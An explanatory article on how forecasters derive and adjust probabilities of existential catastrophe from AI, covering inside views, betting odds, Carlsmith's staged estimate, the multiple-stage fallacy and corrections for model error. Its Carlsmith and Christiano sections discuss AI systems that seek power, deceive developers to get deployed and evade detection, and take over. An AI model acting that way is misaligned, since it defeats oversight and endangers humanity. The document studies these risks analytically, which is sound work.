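# Inside-view estimates and betting odds in forecasting existential risk

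## What the two numbers mean

In forecasting existential risk, an inside-view estimate is the probability of catastrophe a person gets from their own causal model. Betting odds are the probability the same person holds after allowing for other people's views and the chance that the model is wrong. In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the existential threat from AI at more than 50% by his own reckoning, and at 10 to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

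An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that leaves some people alive, so nobody can consistently give it a lower probability than extinction alone. When the suspected cause is AI, people informally call the probability P(doom), though the exact event and time span vary by speaker. These figures now reach a wide public. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, in September 2026 put the chance that humanity dies out within ten years at more than 10%. The event and period are clear, but it is unclear whether he had already adjusted his estimate to account for people who disagree with him.

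### The question on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. One member had noticed confusion about whether people were giving their inside view or their betting odds when asked for their P(doom). By February 2023 the member had asked there, in *When people ask for your P(doom)*, which of the two people give by default and what their number is for each.

The confusion continued in the replies. One reader took "betting odds" literally and objected that bettors should ignore any disaster that would kill them, since their winnings would be worthless. The asker replied that this was not the intended meaning and defined both terms. "Betting odds" meant "your actual belief after factoring in other people's opinions", and "inside view" meant what a person's models predict "before factoring in other opinions or the possibility of being completely wrong".

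Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he gives his independent impression, which he equated with the asker's inside view. He added that his all-things-considered belief is pretty similar. The gap between the two numbers varies from person to person, and Hinton's differ by a factor of more than two and a half.

Another respondent admitted to often giving neither number, and usually gives a "signaling answer" instead, partly to start an interesting conversation and find out what the other person thinks. The respondent then gave a 15% chance that most humans will die at the same time as the respondent, and an 80% chance that humanity will be wiped out within a few hundred years. Changing only the event and the time span raised the figure more than fivefold.

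### Four numbers

The asker's definitions leave a gap between the "inside view" and the "betting odds". Someone who has allowed for the chance that their model is badly wrong, but has ignored what everyone else believes, has a number that fits neither definition. Michael Aird, who writes about existential risk, had already described a number of that kind in *Independent impressions* (2021). He defined an independent impression as what a person would believe if they were not updating on disagreement with their peers. The person may take account of other people's reasons, so far as they know them, but not of the mere fact that other people hold their beliefs.

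With that gap filled there are four numbers. Take an imaginary forecaster who works through them in order:

1. The model's output. She has a causal model of how a catastrophe would come about, step by step, and it gives 60%. This is what the asker called the inside view.
2. The independent impression. She knows she may have left out a step, or misjudged how the steps depend on one another, and that without the model she would have guessed much lower. She moves to 40%.
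3. The all-things-considered probability. Most of the people whose judgment she trusts put the risk below 10%. She cannot find the flaw in their reasoning, or in her own, and moves to 20%. Forecasters would call this her betting odds.
4. The betting price. Someone offers her a contract that pays $100 after a catastrophe. At 20% a fair price is $20, yet she would pay almost nothing, because she would have no use for the money.

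The corrections can also raise an estimate. A forecaster whose model gives 1% may raise it after considering that the model could have missed a whole route to disaster, and raise it again after learning that well-informed people say 10%.

Strictly, the asker's inside view differs from Aird's independent impression, although Shah treated them as the same thing, as did a reader who proposed "independent impressions" as the clearer name. The asker's inside view excludes the possibility of being completely wrong, whereas an independent impression excludes only deference; because it is a belief, it should include a person's doubts about their own model. The imaginary forecaster's inside view is 60%, and their independent impression is 40%. Anyone reading a published "inside view" figure needs to find out whether the forecaster already discounted it for model error, because discounting it again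 will make it too low.

Aird's example shows the later step, from independent impression to all-things-considered belief. He found it plausible that an unrecoverable dystopia is more likely than extinction, and that such risks deserve more priority than they get. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so he shifted his all-things-considered belief partway toward the more common view. He used that belief to guide his research and career, but still kept track of his independent impression and sometimes reported it.

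People may not be able to keep the two apart in practice. One of Aird's readers expected them to mix. Another thought it hard to keep them separate for long, because what peers believe will almost certainly influence a person's independent beliefs too. An independent impression is what a person would think if they ignored other people's views, and a researcher who has spent ten years among colleagues whose estimate is 50% has no reliable way to remove their influence.

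### The older contrast: case details and reference classes

"Inside view" had a different meaning before it reached this debate: Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used it in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to mean forecasting a project from its plan and the details of the case. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how a class of similar cases turned out. Forecasters now call the outside view reference class forecasting.

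Their example comes from 1976, when Kahneman was working with a team on a course in judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many more months a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams had fared from the same point. The expert said about 40% had given up, and he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage, which ends with the team quietly dropping the forecast and finishing the project some eight years later.

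Kahneman explained in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the first estimates were so far off because the team had extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were easier than the ones to come, and from a period when its commitment was probably at its peak. Nobody could have listed the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic troubles ahead. Each was unlikely, but the chance that something would go wrong in a big project was high. He recommends starting from the record of the reference class and adjusting for what is known about the case. He also warned against treating the story as proof that the outside view works, because the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast was "surely a fluke". He said the case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds.

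Kahneman and Lovallo's distinction concerns what a forecast is based on, while the LessWrong distinction concerns whose judgment it includes. The curriculum story shows that a forecast can include other people's judgment and still take the inside view. If Kahneman had averaged his colleagues' estimates, he would have taken their opinions into account, as an all-things-considered forecaster should, but he would still have arrived at about two years, because all of them had taken the inside view. The estimate of seven to ten years came from one man's memory of other projects, not from anyone else's forecast. When a reader suggested the names "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs", Aird replied with the general point that an independent impression can rest on reference classes, and the peers who disagree with it may be reasoning from case details.

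Both uses are still current. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives the reference-class meaning as the main one and adds that people also use the terms to distinguish individual reasoning from reasoning that takes account of other people's views.

### Kokotajlo's objection to "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wanted people to stop using the phrase "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), he listed from memory what dozens of people, himself included, had described to him as taking the outside view. The list included using reference classes, extrapolating a trend, blending several methods by feel, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to expert surveys or conventional wisdom, giving an idea less credence because it sounds like science fiction, and starting from a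 low intuitive prior. His list for "inside view" was almost as mixed, and Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both lists.

Part of the complaint was that the term is ambiguous. A person who says something is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or may only have a feeling that it is weird. Kokotajlo guessed that about 20% of uses involved reference classes. He also thought the other methods had a reputation they had not earned. Evidence supports reference class forecasting, but someone who suspects a bias, adjusts an estimate by instinct and calls the result the outside view is claiming that evidence for a different procedure.

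He offered a set of narrower terms instead, two of which are relevant to the four numbers. He kept "independent impression" for what a person would think if they deferred to nobody. He used "it seems to me that" for what they would think if they also didn't try to correct for their own biases. His example was someone to whom artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) seems imminent, but who knows they are probably getting caught up in the hype. That phrase describes an estimate close to the model's output, before any self-correction.

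Several readers defended the terms "inside view" and "outside view". One had hardly ever seen the loose usage, which was a fair challenge because Kokotajlo was relying on what he called fuzzy memory. Another thought the lists were more orderly than they look, because the "outside" entries are ways of looking for patterns and the "inside" entries are ways of tracing mechanisms, and it helps to know which kind of argument one is hearing. A third view was that the terms are relative. A general trend in computing power is an outside view compared with a detailed account of how a chip works, but an inside view compared with a still broader prior. The sharpest critic found the distinction useful in daily life and objected to a permanent ban. This critic argued that people should be forbidden a word only until they have worked out what they meant by it. Kokotajlo called that milder version very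 sensible but stood by his own.

Someone who hears a P(doom) estimate needs to know whether the speaker has counted other people's opinions. Telling patterns apart from mechanisms doesn't help much with that, though the defenders have a case that the distinction is worth making. Kokotajlo puts deference to a large group on his "outside" list and deference to a few trusted people on his "inside" list, so someone who reports an "inside view" of 50% may simply be repeating their friends' opinion.

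### Odds, log-odds and events that can happen only once

Odds express a probability p as the ratio p/(1−p), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Someone who believes that probability would expect to break even by staking $1 on the event against someone else's $4, because their expected gain (one fifth of $4) and expected loss (four fifths of $1) are both 80 cents.

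Log-odds are the logarithm of the same ratio, ln(p/(1−p)). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above.

| Probability | Odds for the event | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.41 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

Log-odds are convenient because a forecaster can add up independent pieces of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who sees new evidence multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Someone at 1 to 4 who sees evidence with a ratio of four moves to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent piece of the same strength moves them to 4 to 1, or 80%. In log-odds, they go from −1.39 to 0 to 1.39, adding 1.39 each time. If the second piece only repeats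 the first, adding it counts the same evidence twice.

Log-odds also show the size of a correction better than percentage points do. The imaginary forecaster cut her figure by 20 points twice, from 60% to 40% to allow for model error and then from 40% to 20% to allow for other people's views. The first cut divided her odds by 2.25 and the second by 2.67, so she made the larger correction for other people's views. Percentage points are very misleading when probabilities are small. A drop from 1% to 0.1% is less than one point, but it reduces the risk by a factor of ten.

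A 20% probability can mean different things for an event that happens once or never. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out three main concepts of probability: how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of a system that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, like the chance that a particular radium atom will decay within 10,000 years.

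It is hard to treat the probability of a single event as a fact about the world. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* uses the example of asking, in June 2016, whether Hillary Clinton would win that year's US presidential election. A strict frequentist, who defines probability as frequency over many repetitions, can say nothing rigorous about one election. Someone who believes each event has an objective chance can ask what Clinton's was, but would learn little about it from a prediction market that rose from 60% to 80% in a week, since the real chance would hardly have changed that fast.

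Inside-view estimates and betting odds both make most sense as degrees of confidence. A forecaster who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% may think the outcome is already largely determined by how hard advanced AI is to control, and be 80% confident that it is easy enough. Her 20% then reflects her limited knowledge rather than chance in the world. Other people may know some of what she doesn't, which is the reason to consult their opinions.

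Degrees of confidence still have to obey the axioms of probability. If a forecaster gives 12% to extinction and 8% to a permanent collapse that falls short of it, she is committed to 20% for existential catastrophe and 80% for its absence. The term "betting odds" comes from a traditional way to measure a degree of confidence, which is to ask at what odds the person would take either side of a bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, the betting interpretation is incomplete because a bet cannot elicit anyone's probability for an event if nobody can verify whether it took place. Human extinction comes close to being such an event, since nobody would be left to confirm it or to pay.

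## Building a probability from a causal model

The imaginary forecaster's first number, 60%, came from a causal model. Forecasters can do the arithmetic in such a model by hand. They mostly make mistakes before the arithmetic, by leaving the question vague or choosing stages that don't fit the risk. Some make mistakes afterwards, when they average over uncertain inputs.

### Fixing the question

A forecaster has to settle which event the number is for, by when, from what cause and on what conditions. Paul Christiano, who used to lead language model alignment at OpenAI, gave two figures on a podcast in 2023. He saw perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, and something nearer 50-50 for doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) printed them side by side. They answer different questions, and after people misread them Christiano published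 a list of estimates with each question spelled out. Four of them show the range:

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| AI takes over, whether humans or earlier AI systems built it | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labor obsolete. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It website, includes only the last two rows, so it omits the 15%.

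The rows overlap. Christiano's 22% for takeover includes 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI systems had built. His 20% for mass death consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as war or terrorism with more destructive weapons. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for those other deaths and a further 15% for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia. The takeover and mass death estimates are nearly equal, but they overlap by only 11 points. In the other half of the takeover cases, most people survive the ten years.

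His ten-year deadline starts when somebody builds powerful AI, so anyone who wants his probability for 2050 needs to combine his estimate with a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so his probability of extinction in those ten years is at most 20% and could be much lower.

An estimate's conditions are the easiest part to overlook. Christiano's figures assume that people do their best to prevent a catastrophe. One reader put the risk above 95% if society fails to respond effectively. Christiano answered with about 50% for a takeover if nobody made any policy effort. He soon restated this as 50% for takeover by human-built systems alone, with the risk eventually rising to 80 or 90% if the neglect continued indefinitely. Part of their disagreement was real, but they were also assuming different things. Christiano assumed no effort, while the reader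 assumed that whatever effort people made would be inadequate, which implies a high risk almost by definition. Christiano doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation.

He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The difference between 20% and 22% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 15% and 46% is meaningful because the 46% event includes the 15% event and has to be more probable on any day he answers.

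### Carlsmith's six premises

With the question fixed, a forecaster can break the event into stages that all have to happen. The rule for combining three stages is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. The rule is exact even when the stages influence one another, provided the forecaster estimates each one as if the earlier ones had already happened.

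Most later staged estimates of AI risk start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI that seeks power over people in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

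| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the rows above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
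| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth rows lower the final probability most. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system with no tendency to seek power. He was less sure how often a system that would seek power could pass for safe. A system that deceives its developers must aim to get deployed and must go undetected by people looking for deception. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than all of humanity permanently losing control. He still thought things would look dire once damage reached that level, and went no lower than 40%.

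Carlsmith estimated the probability of his fourth premise, that misbehaving AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, on the assumption that his second and third premises were true. Those premises describe a world where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, so he gave the fourth a much higher probability than it might seem to deserve on its own. He left a 35% chance that it was false, mainly because smaller failures would probably come first and provoke a response.

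The layout lets readers replace a single input. Carlsmith invited people to use their own forecast of AI progress, and a reader in 2026 who regards the first premise as practically settled gets 7.9% from the other five. In May 2022 he raised his own total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. His original total ranged from about 1% with low-end inputs to about 40% with high-end inputs, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about.

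Carlsmith's 5% already includes some allowance for model error, so it isn't a pure inside-view estimate. He had a background sense that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong, and he knew that his friends and colleagues were selected for worrying about AI. He wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into the six probabilities, but he didn't state how much he had adjusted for them.

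Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, including Kokotajlo, for reviews. Some thought Carlsmith's estimate was too high, and others thought it was too low. One reviewer thought people would find it much easier to correct a misbehaving system than Carlsmith presumed, since it would not emerge in isolation. This reviewer thought catastrophe would require either long-running deception coordinated across many systems or a very sudden jump in capability, and put the risk substantially lower. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the forecaster Eli Lifland thought the layout of Carlsmith's table pushed everyone who used it toward low answers. A reader who shares the objection about correction can change a row of the table, but one who agrees with Soares and Lifland needs a different table.

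Asteroid impact shows how much of this judgment a forecaster can avoid when the risk has a measurable rate. Astronomers can estimate the rate by dating craters and counting the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. Suppose that strikes above a certain size happen once every ten million years on average, which is an invented figure. The chance of at least one in the next century is then 1 − e^(−100/10,000,000), or about one in 100,000. The forecaster still has to guess how likely such a strike is to end humanity's prospects rather than only kill a great many people, because no civilization has been through one. But the forecaster multiplies that guess by a chance calculated from a measured rate, so it can only lower the estimate. Carlsmith had no measured rate for any of his six rows.

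### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI extinction, thinks staged estimates tend to come out far too low, and he named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

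A single upset can't refute a 2% forecast, since 2% events do happen. A more informative comparison is with prediction markets, which in March 2016 gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention once he had them. Arbital points out that those stage probabilities would have sounded overconfident in the abstract.

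Part of the difficulty is that people tend to revise their opinions too little for something they are only supposing. Someone estimating Silver's fifth stage has to suppose that Trump won the first four, and then change their opinion of him as much as they would if they had watched it happen. An extreme example is a jar of jelly beans that are either all red, all green or all blue. The chance that 100 draws all come out blue is one in three, because the first bean reveals the color of the rest. A forecaster who gives every draw a one in three chance and multiplies gets about 2 in 10^48. A milder form of this mistake is easy to make with AI. If aligning advanced systems turns out to be hard, that should raise the probability of several later stages at once.

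People also avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose an event depends on six stages, and the right probability for each is 80%, which gives the event a 26% chance. A cautious forecaster who says 60% for each stage gets under 5%, and will get even less if someone persuades them to split the stages further. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic has an incentive to split them. Liam Robins's estimate of AI risk uses eleven claims, so this error could lower it more than Carlsmith's, which uses six.

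Finally, the event may happen without every stage in the model. Carlsmith accepted this about his own model and called the result a lower bound. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy one that didn't look attractive. Systems that fall short of his definition might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, but that covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI. In Christiano's list, takeover accounts for 22 of his 46 points, and the other 24 come from routes that Carlsmith set aside, which suggests how much a wider question can add. An early reader of Carlsmith's draft warned that a narrow definition moves risk into categories nobody is estimating, and can leave people falsely reassured.

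Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended decomposition in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky called his staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. Another defender joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the product rule is false. On this view, the rule is fine, and forecasters go wrong by treating optional stages as required or failing to condition on the earlier ones, errors they can look for and fix.

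Carlsmith defended the method on other grounds, arguing that someone who forecasts the conclusion directly, or uses only two or three premises, may hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. Evidence of bias in one method doesn't establish that another is less biased. As a check, he recast his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think the check proved much, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had deliberately made the versions agree. A forecaster who estimated the short version first, or had somebody else do it, would learn more from the comparison.

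The bias can also run the other way. Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe, when one could as well ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose a forecaster habitually gives each step 70%. If the forecaster names four steps to disaster, disaster has a 24% chance. If the forecaster instead names four steps to safety, safety has a 24% chance and disaster has 76%. The result depends largely on which outcome is broken into steps.

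Lists of independent dangers inflate a total in a similar way. Ten routes to disaster at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one occurring. If the true probability of each were 5%, the chance would be 40%.

The choice between these layouts depends on what happens by default, which no rule of probability can determine. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that any one of his premises was false. For someone who believes that, a chain of steps to disaster is a fair description. Soares thinks disaster will happen unless several efforts succeed, so he has good reason to reject the chain. Their disagreement is about AI, and a forecaster should form a view on it before multiplying any probabilities.

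### Averaging over uncertain inputs

Carlsmith's inputs could reasonably be higher or lower, and his total ranged from 1% to 40% as he changed them. A forecaster with such a range still has to report one number. In 2022 a health economist argued in an essay that the usual way of arriving at that number makes AI risk look much too high. The essay, which set out to "dissolve" most of the risk, was an entry in a prize contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at about 15% if advanced AI is invented.

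The economist surveyed 42 people from LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten about the probabilities of stages modeled on Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline. Taken at face value, their answers implied an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The economist then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humanity sees no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the picks together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more.

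The lopsided shape comes from multiplying the answers. One very low answer makes the product small, and a very high answer at another stage can't offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10%, for example, give a product of about 1.3%, which stays the same even if the sixth answer is 100%.

The economist summarized the 5,000 results by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back to a probability, which gave the essay's headline figure of 1.6%. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers, and very small numbers pull it down much further than they pull down the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. The arithmetic mean of the same results was about 9.6%.

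The arithmetic mean is the right average for anyone who has to bet. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the arithmetic mean is 15%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 2.0%. In 2,000 worlds, half of each kind, about one low-risk world and 300 high-risk worlds would end in catastrophe, which is 301 out of 2,000, or 15%. An insurer who charged 2% of the payout in every world would be ruined. In general, the probability of an event is found by multiplying the probability of each way the world might be by the probability of the event in that world, then adding the results.

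One critic of the essay made the same point with coins. You win if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose therefore earns you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%. If you used that figure, you would expect to lose $11 on average and would turn down a favorable bet.

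The economist answered that either average is plausibly defensible and that the spread of results matters more than any single summary. This is a significant concession, because the economist had offered 1.6% as the best estimate. Geometric averaging is easier to defend for pooling several people's forecasts of one event, and the critic accepted it for that purpose, but a forecaster's uncertainty about which world she lives in is a different problem.

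Picking answers at random also causes a problem, whichever average one uses. Suppose one respondent gives each of six stages 10%, and another gives each 99%. Multiplied together, their answers come to one in a million and 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should estimate 47%. If a computer mixes their answers stage by stage, the arithmetic mean of the products is only 2.6%, because nearly every mixture contains some of the 10% answers. But the two respondents probably disagree about something general, such as how hard AI is to control, in which case the mixtures describe worlds that neither of them believes in.

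In reply to this objection, the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers together without mixing in other people's. The arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the essay's starting figure of 18.7%. Most of the reduction therefore came from mixing respondents' answers, which nearly halved the number, and from using the geometric mean, which divided the result by six. The economist judged the effect of mixing too large to ignore but not large enough to invalidate the approach. That is fair if the aim is to show how wide the spread is, but the method barely changes the average once both choices are undone.

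The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster's doubts about her own inputs. Suppose a model has two stages, and she thinks the right probability for each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the two doubts are independent, the average risk is 25%, the same as if she had used 50% for both. If both depend on one unknown, so that both stages are at 20% or both are at 80%, the risk is either 4% or 64%, and the average is 34%. Positively correlated doubts raise the average, and doubts about AI are often related. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges for his premises, and noted that this did not capture some of these correlations.

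The spread, unlike the average, shows what would be worth finding out. In the survey, self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while everyone else put it at roughly one in two. That stage accounted for almost all the difference between the two groups' totals. The economist wanted funders to spend much more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and containment is an obvious place to start. A forecaster torn between 0.1% and 30% should bet at 15% today, but a study that settled which was right would move her odds a long way and could change her plans as much.

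## Adjusting the model's number for error and for other people's views

Averaging over uncertain inputs accounts for the doubts a forecaster has included in her model. The model may also be wrong in ways she hasn't thought of, and people who have studied the same risk may disagree with her. It makes sense to correct for model error first, because the corrected figure is her independent impression, which she then weighs against other people's views.

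### When the model may be broken

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to believe after reading a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The people who wrote it may have made a mistake, so the number they have worked out is the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. A reader who wants the probability of the catastrophe itself needs two more numbers:

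P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

X is the catastrophe, and P(flawed) is the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. P(X | flawed), called the fallback here, is the probability readers would give to the catastrophe if they learned of such a mistake.

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also only one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the safety report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than an accident that rare.

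Ord and colleagues focus on tiny probabilities but note that the same doubt lowers very high ones. The correction always pulls an estimate toward the fallback. With a 1% fallback, a model that gives 42% and has a 20% chance of being worthless yields a corrected estimate of 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 34%. If the model gives 0.01%, the chance of a flaw is 10% and the fallback is 2%, the corrected estimate is 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.21%, which is 21 times the model's number.

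| Model's number | Chance of a flaw | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 20% | 1% | 34% |
| 42% | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.019% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 2% | 0.21% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |

A tenfold change in the fallback hardly affects the result for the high estimate. The result for the low estimate depends almost entirely on the fallback, and the model's own number soon becomes irrelevant.

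Doubt about a model rarely turns a high estimate into a low one. To get from 42% to 5% with a fallback estimate of 1%, a forecaster has to think the model is about 90% likely to be worthless, in which case she might as well put it aside. The imaginary forecaster who moved from 60% to 40% to allow for model error was fairly harsh on herself, because with a fallback of 10%, that move implies a 40% chance that her model is worthless.

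To estimate the chance of a flaw in an argument, Ord and colleagues ask whether its background theory is adequate, whether the model built on that theory is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct. In a staged estimate of AI risk, the theory might be that capable systems tend to seek power. The model is the list of stages, and the calculation multiplies their probabilities. Someone who gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 80% if the theory is adequate, and the calculation a 99% chance of being correct should give the whole argument about a 71% chance of being sound.

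Mistakes are common even when people try hard to avoid them. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven used about 30 steps to estimate a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

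Those arguments were in physics, where researchers can test theories by experiment. Nobody has tested a staged model of AI takeover against an actual case, so a 20% chance of a serious flaw is easy to defend and may be too low.

A second argument reduces the chance that both arguments fail, provided it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. If two independent models each have a 20% chance of being worthless, there is only a 4% chance that both are. Physicists took this approach when assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole. They argued that such black holes should evaporate, that any which didn't evaporate should be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two estimates of AI risk that start from Carlsmith's premises offer much less protection against error.

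### Choosing the fallback

Ord and colleagues thought the fallback was the hardest number in the formula to estimate. As an example, they used the Large Hadron Collider and assumed that running it would be acceptable if the expected death toll were no more than 1,000. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They considered it overly bold to assume a probability that low without a further argument.

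A natural starting point for the fallback is the estimate the forecaster would have given before she built the model. Zero is almost always wrong, because a mistake in an argument for danger doesn't show that there is no danger. If she plans to count other people's forecasts separately later, she should also avoid basing the fallback on them, since that would count their opinions twice.

Forecasters can also adjust for the long record of failed predictions of doom. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) listed religious prophets, Malthusians, and people who expected nuclear weapons or climate change to kill everyone. He lowered his estimate of AI risk by a quarter because none of them had been right by June 2025. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in n trials, gives 1/(n + 2). After 50 failed predictions, the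 chance that the next one is right would be about 2%.

That figure depends on which predictions belong in the class, and Robins changed his mind about that in 2026. He now thought most prophecies of the end of the world had come from cranks, cults and grifters who understood little of the science, whereas Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers were warning about AI. He preferred a class of warnings by leading experts that innovations in their own field might cause human extinction. Besides AI, the only case he could find was nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule gives 33% for a class with one failure in it, but that number comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption of 50%. It is also too early to count the warning about nuclear weapons as a failure, because the weapons still exist.

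Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute, in which each side insists on the comparison that suits it, "reference class tennis". A forecaster can learn more by asking why the earlier predictions failed. The failure of a prophecy based on scripture is little evidence against an argument based on engineering. Malthusian predictions are more relevant, because they rested on a causal model and people found ways around the shortages it predicted. Someone who expects AI developers to find ways around the dangers of AI can reasonably lower the fallback.

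### What survivors can learn from surviving

A more basic objection is that nobody would be here to count a prediction of extinction that had come true. People who look back always find that humanity has survived, whether their world is safe or dangerous. On this view, the absence of past extinctions has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's odds. Robins mentioned this survivorship bias in 2025 but applied his discount anyway. In 2026 he treated it as a decisive reason to drop the discount.

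Physicists faced the same problem with the collider at Brookhaven. High-energy particles from space have struck the Earth throughout its history without destroying it, which seemed to show that the collider was safe. As Ord and colleagues recount, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after the collider began running, that observers in a universe where such collisions do destroy planets would also find their own planet intact. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with a model of when planets formed. If planets were destroyed at a high rate, most observers would live early in the universe's history, before their planets were likely to have been destroyed, and Earth formed too late to fit that pattern. They put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

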